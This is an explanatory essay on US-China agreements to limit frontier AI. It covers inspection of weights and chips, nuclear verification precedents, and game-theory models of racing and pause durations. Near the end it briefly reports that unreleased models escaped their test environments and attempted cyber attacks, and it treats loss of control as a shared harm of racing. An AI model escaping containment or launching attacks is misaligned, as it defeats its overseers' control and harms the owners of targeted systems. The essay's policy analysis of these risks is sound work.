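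The conflict may not have been decisive in all these cases, because governments had other reasons to reject limits. But the argument fits frontier AI well. An inspector could copy a model's weights and leave with the whole model, which isn't possible with a warhead. Even a list of data centres could help a rival plan sabotage. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk.

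### Showing less to the inspector

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower access, and a sensor at one factory identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

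Baker and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for models. The two states would set up a small "trusted cluster", with chips that the inspecting state supplied and operated. The state under inspection would guard the building and control everything that left it. It would bring in its weights and logs, the inspectors would run agreed tests, and only the results would come out. Answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions would give the inspectors 1,000 bits of information, a tiny fraction of the nearly 13 trillion bits in a 1.6-terabyte model.

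A chip feature called confidential computing aims to let two parties combine encrypted data for one approved program and nothing else. Britain's AISI has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those organisations were on friendly terms, and current chips are probably not secure enough to protect a frontier model from a hostile intelligence service.

The two governments could also appoint a neutral inspection body that would report only whether each side was complying. They would have to trust it to resist infiltration, but the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspectors in Iraq for its own spying.

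In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe suggest making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI instead of trying to control AI as a whole. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry hidden markers or run on distinctive hardware, and would audit them. This could work for weapons such as drones and missiles, but it is less promising for a model like Mythos, which a military could use unmodified. A government hiding a military system could also leave the marker off.

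All these arrangements protect secrets only at sites a state has agreed to open. To rule out hidden data centres, inspectors would sometimes need to enter military bases that use suspicious amounts of electricity. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had the same difficulty. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

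### What nuclear inspectors can count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert material from civilian programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the agency concentrates on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Producing this material usually takes large plants or releases traces that instruments can detect, but a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory.

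Inspectors can also account for nuclear material. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find only 82, the missing eight are roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. This doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original where it was. An inspector who finds a model in its declared place still can't tell whether another copy exists.

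Chips are a better equivalent of fissile material, since factories make a limited number and a chip can't be in two places at once. But a chip can still do forbidden work while it is where it is supposed to be. Vaynman and Volpe also point out that states could open nuclear power plants to inspectors at modest risk because the plants reveal little about a country's other military forces, whereas data centres would reveal much more.

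Nuclear inspections have also missed undeclared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret programme while the IAEA was checking its declared facilities. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access, but only in countries that consent to it.

The IAEA has used the same eight-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limits as algorithms improved, and each reduction would extend the agreement to smaller sites, which are harder to find.

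## When mutual restraint pays and how long it can last

Even a perfect inspection system would help two governments only if both already wanted an agreement. Each has to decide whether it would gain from holding back, which depends partly on what it expects the other to do.

### The choice as a game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the decision to a game between two countries. Each is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. A country can develop it at a baseline pace or race, which means going faster by neglecting safety. One of the two will get there first. The game has four inputs:

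- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
- *B* is the value of getting it second.
- *x* is the chance that a country holding back still gets there first when the other races. It is below 50%.
- *c* is the harm that both countries suffer if either of them races, for instance because the system escapes control.

If the other country holds back, racing pays when:

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains from its better chance of being first. With invented values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 30% for *x*, it equals 16. The table shows what each country can expect if the shared harm is smaller or larger than 16.

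| | Shared harm of 10 | Shared harm of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | 66 for the racer, 34 for the other | 46 for the racer, 14 for the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 30 each |

With a harm of 10, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 30, a country whose rival holds back does better by holding back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing, because it gets 30 instead of 14. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once the countries reach them.

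Fortune (2026) published an argument that competition between the United States and China has the structure of a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to cooperate will go after a rabbit.

The more harm two governments expect from a race, the less they need to trust each other to avoid it. In the example with a harm of 30, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 53% chance that its rival will too (16 divided by 30). If the harm were 50, a 32% chance would be enough.

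Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm is the same whether one country races or both do. That may be wrong, since two reckless projects could be more dangerous than one. If a second racer raised the harm from 30 to 50, a country that raced against a racing rival would get 10 instead of 14. It would then do better to hold back whether or not its rival raced.

Real governments make this choice more than once. Abraham and colleagues extend the game to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, and let the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. These earnings matter more when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and cooperation can then last if both countries earn more by holding back together than by racing together. They can sustain it by threatening to race forever after a single breach. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is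 less future cooperation to lose. It also works only if each side can tell when the other has broken the agreement.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models two countries that can sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but if they play only once, each does better by sabotaging the other. The one-round game therefore ends in mutual sabotage, the outcome that supporters of deterrence by sabotage hope both sides will fear enough to avoid.

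### Restraint or a lead

In November 2026, Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. By the reasoning above, this is right if both governments fear the race more than they value the lead, and if each has good reason to expect the other to hold back. Their second article, on auditing, addresses the latter condition.

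*Against racing to AGI* shows how someone who starts from a prisoner's dilemma might come to favour restraint. It first ranks racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a mutual race at 2 and holding back alone at 0. The numbers only show the order of preference. The paper then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, because a race raises several risks, including war and loss of control. It also lowers racing alone to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not get far enough ahead to dominate the others.

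Those figures alone don't favour restraint. Under them, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. The paper therefore also relies on the claims that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

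People who favour a lead think the rival is probably pursuing one too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises their argument as the claim that if we don't build advanced AI, they will, and that would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Supporters expect the most capable AI to bring military superiority, and would rather a democracy had it. They also argue that safety researchers need the strongest models to study and to use as assistants, so slowing frontier development would slow safety work too.

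A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. A country six months ahead can use some of that time to test a dangerous model without falling behind, which a country level with its rival can't do. But a government that treats every lost month as a danger probably won't be willing to use its lead that way.

According to an argument published in Lawfare, whether restraint pays depends on how far one state is ahead of the other. A state with a large lead has reason to keep racing, but two states that are level, and that each face ruin if they lose, have reason to agree on a draw. On this view, China's progress since 2025 should have made an agreement more attractive to Washington, though it may also have made one harder to keep.

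### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause between the two countries could last. His model begins with the country that is behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Its rate of progress is:

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × *e*^(*γt*) × *r*(*B*) + *δ* × (*F* − *B*)

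- *B* is the follower's capability and *F* is the leader's. On Gan's scale, 0 is AI that can do machine-learning engineering by itself, and 1 is AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- *a* is the speed of the follower's own research at the start.
- *e*^(*γt*) is the growth in its research capacity after *t* months. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so this term doubles every year.
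- *r*(*B*) is the help that AI gives to AI research. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, set at 10.6%.

If the follower overtakes the leader, it has nothing left to copy and the diffusion term drops to zero.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader halts at 0. The table comes from running the equation with Gan's values and a starting gap of 100.

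| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from own research | Monthly progress from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 66 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 18 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |

The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because it has less to copy as it gets closer. At the start, diffusion supplies 81% of its progress. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months.

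The leader could therefore halt on its own for up to a year without losing first place. But milder one-sided restraint can do harm. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader slows down whenever the monthly risk from its own models would exceed a ceiling. If the leader had no rivals, this would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With an unrestrained follower, the ceiling raises the chance that either country causes one from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down just when the models are most dangerous and the follower catches up. This is a serious argument against one-sided restraint, but it doesn't apply when both countries stop.

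### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If both countries stop making their models more capable but continue their safety research, the gap between them stays the same. Their compute keeps growing, though, because they still build data centres to serve customers. If the follower secretly resumes after a year, its own research starts out twice as fast as it would have on the first day, and it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it resumes after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

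Gan treats the leader's response window as this shrinking catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. As the window shortens, inspectors have to find a breakout sooner. Faster inspection costs more, and the agreement fails when its total cost exceeds its value.

To find that point, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out undetected, it gets 3.2 and the country still waiting gets 0.6. Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0.

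Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. A cheater then has a 32% chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2, which averages 2.5, the same as the payoff from pausing together. With a 12-month window, inspectors can reach 32% even if they take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme. A shorter window requires faster detection. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will accept inspections that reduce its payoff by more than that.

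| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough inspection | Does the agreement hold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If inspection cost half as much, the agreement would hold until the window fell to about 3.5 months, at month 31.8. By then a follower would need just over four months to catch up and the planned 36-month pause would have about four months left, so the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. If inspection cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to pause.

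In this model, inspection deters a breakout by making it unprofitable on average, but a country that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut that chance to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on inspection, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a breakout would therefore not sign.

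### Which assumptions set the date

Nobody has measured most of Gan's inputs. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though the lag is roughly in line with the hacking tests of 2026. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of inspection himself, and writes that there is no evidence to guide the figures for what each country gains from survival and control. The 18.9 months is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast, and it changes a great deal when the inputs change.

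| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, instead of half | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
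| Full-speed progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The cost of inspection and the growth of compute matter most among the inputs that Gan varies one at a time in his supplement. The pace of AI progress hardly matters, although people argue about it far more. Safety research makes pausing together safer and therefore more valuable, which leaves more to spend on inspection and makes cheating less tempting.

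The values of the outcomes matter at least as much. In the main example, Gan gives a mutual race a 40% chance of catastrophe. In his simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%, so the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a breakout by racing. The leader's threat to resume becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, so the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the agreement fails almost at once because there is too little to gain. Such an agreement seems to need governments that fear a race, but not so much that they would refuse to resume one.

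Another assumption is that being overtaken is a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the halted leader, but if the leader restarts on schedule, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. A breakout matters only if the follower can use its temporary lead, perhaps to disable the leader's projects. If it can't, the leader could tolerate a much shorter window.

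Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the only drawback of inspection is its financial cost. Coe and Vaynman's work suggests that what the inspectors learn is often a greater drawback. Including it in the model would bring the date forward, perhaps to the first day. On the other hand, the model covers one decision at a time, and the prospect of renewing an agreement for years could make both countries more willing to keep it.

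### When the rivals are nearly equal

If a follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it at the start takes about 2.7 times as much inspection. At the baseline inspection cost, the agreement never begins, though it could if that cost were halved.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. Gan's result then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is a year of full-speed progress, the agreement holds until month 12.4. If it is six months, the agreement never holds.

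Close rivals may want a truce more than distant ones do, but each has less time to respond if the other cheats, which weakens the case for one. When the gap is large, the leader has plenty of time to respond but less reason to agree to one.

China may be closer to the difficult case than the main example suggests. In that example, Gan's follower does as much research of its own as it could with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh of the United States' compute, which would give it 38% of the leader's research speed under Gan's rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Gan's closest cases are followers with 27% and 42% of the leader's research speed, which still start six months behind and moving at the same pace. In those cases, the agreement holds until month 8.0 and month 2.5, respectively. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the laboratories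 knows how much Chinese compute goes into research.

If Washington is right that distillation explains most of China's progress, China would catch up slowly during a pause, so the pause could last longer. It would be shorter if Chinese developers are right that their own engineering matters more.

A country can also lengthen the window by making itself harder to copy. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Better security at American laboratories could therefore protect secrets and also make an agreement easier to keep.

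### The terms on offer

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most ambitious proposal. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters. Each country's research would be open to the other.

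Five years is far longer than any agreement in Gan's tables, although he models a pause at an earlier stage of AI development. He suggests tightening the standard of detection over time or restarting earlier. Under the equation, limiting compute as well would also help. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing when the pause began, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however late in the pause it broke out. But both countries would have to stop expanding the data centres that serve their own businesses, which would be a very large sacrifice. Even this wouldn't stop the small experiments that make each chip more productive.

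China may not want a pause that preserves an American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Gan's model gives some support to this. In the model, the follower is more tempted to cheat when it expects a smaller share of control, and the agreement lasts less than three months if the leader would win 60% in a race.

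Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal in which both countries limit their pace. Throttling presumably means holding back China's AI development, most obviously through tighter limits on chips. In the game, the threat makes refusal worse for China, so it gains more by agreeing. Carrying out the threat would also lengthen the window by slowing China's own research.

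The threat could backfire, though. China has to believe that the pressure will stop if it agrees, but the United States tightened its chip rules again days before the November summit. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, had already warned that safety talks might be another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks entirely separate from the economic contest and says existential risks can't become bargaining chips.

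That separation would be hard to maintain. The same leaders negotiate both subjects, often at the same meeting. Yang (2026) notes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the September summit ended with warm words and a two-month extension of the trade truce. Still, a threat that makes China more suspicious could turn a coordination game back into a race, even if it improves the terms on paper.

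China Books Review's *Before parity*, a spring 2026 essay, favours inducements. It appeared soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The essay recommended that the United States use its temporary advantage to set rules before China caught up. A "defensive catch-up period" would apply whenever a new model crossed a defined capability threshold, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models later took the lead. Each country would also refrain from targeting the other's civilian infrastructure, and deeper talks would depend on measurable changes in China's cyber operations.

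In exchange, the United States could let a negotiated list of important Chinese companies test their software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, under a cap on model usage. This would give China some of the defensive benefit without giving it the weights. But the companies would have to show their code to engineers from a rival country, which Beijing might well forbid.

The offer has also lost much of its value. The essay cites an estimate by Anthropic's founder that Chinese developers would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By December, eight months after the announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on British cyber ranges. The United States could make the same offer with a newer model, but the offer would be useful only if it came soon after each advance, and the two governments have rarely negotiated that fast.

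A catch-up period is less demanding than a pause and partly easier to verify. China can see whether an American company has put a model on sale, but not whether American intelligence services are already using it. During the period, those services would have an advantage over every unrepaired network. The essay doesn't specify how long the period should last or who would decide that a model had crossed the threshold.

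Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact based on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact could be easier to sign because neither country has to slow down until a warning sign appears. The difficulty comes at that point, because the country whose model triggered the warning would have to report it and then stop while probably ahead.

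The least demanding option is to talk without agreeing to any limits. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States has a national security interest in AI safety talks even if it doesn't trust China, share its models or slow down. This is probably right about accidents and terrorism, where each country gains from the other's precautions, but such talks do nothing about the danger that comes from the race itself.

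### What Trump and Xi have said

Neither Trump nor Xi publicly committed his country in November to slowing AI development. Trump's undefined "minimum guardrails" and Xi's call to keep AI under human control are both compatible with developing more capable models as fast as possible, and Trump also spoke against strong regulation.

Trump's position fits his administration's earlier statements. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*). MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, quotes the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A government with that aim values the lead very highly, so in the simple game it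 races unless the shared harm looks very large.

Some influential Americans do think the risk looks large. By early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower frontier development, after unreleased models escaped from their test environments and attempted cyber attacks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. So far, these fears have led to a dialogue and a plan for reporting incidents.

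Xi's position is less clear. China endorsed multilateral oversight of AI at the same Security Council meeting, and a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader. But endorsing oversight in general is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Xi could make his intentions clearer by saying which inspections China would accept if the United States accepted them too. Trump could do the same, and would risk little if he expects China to refuse.
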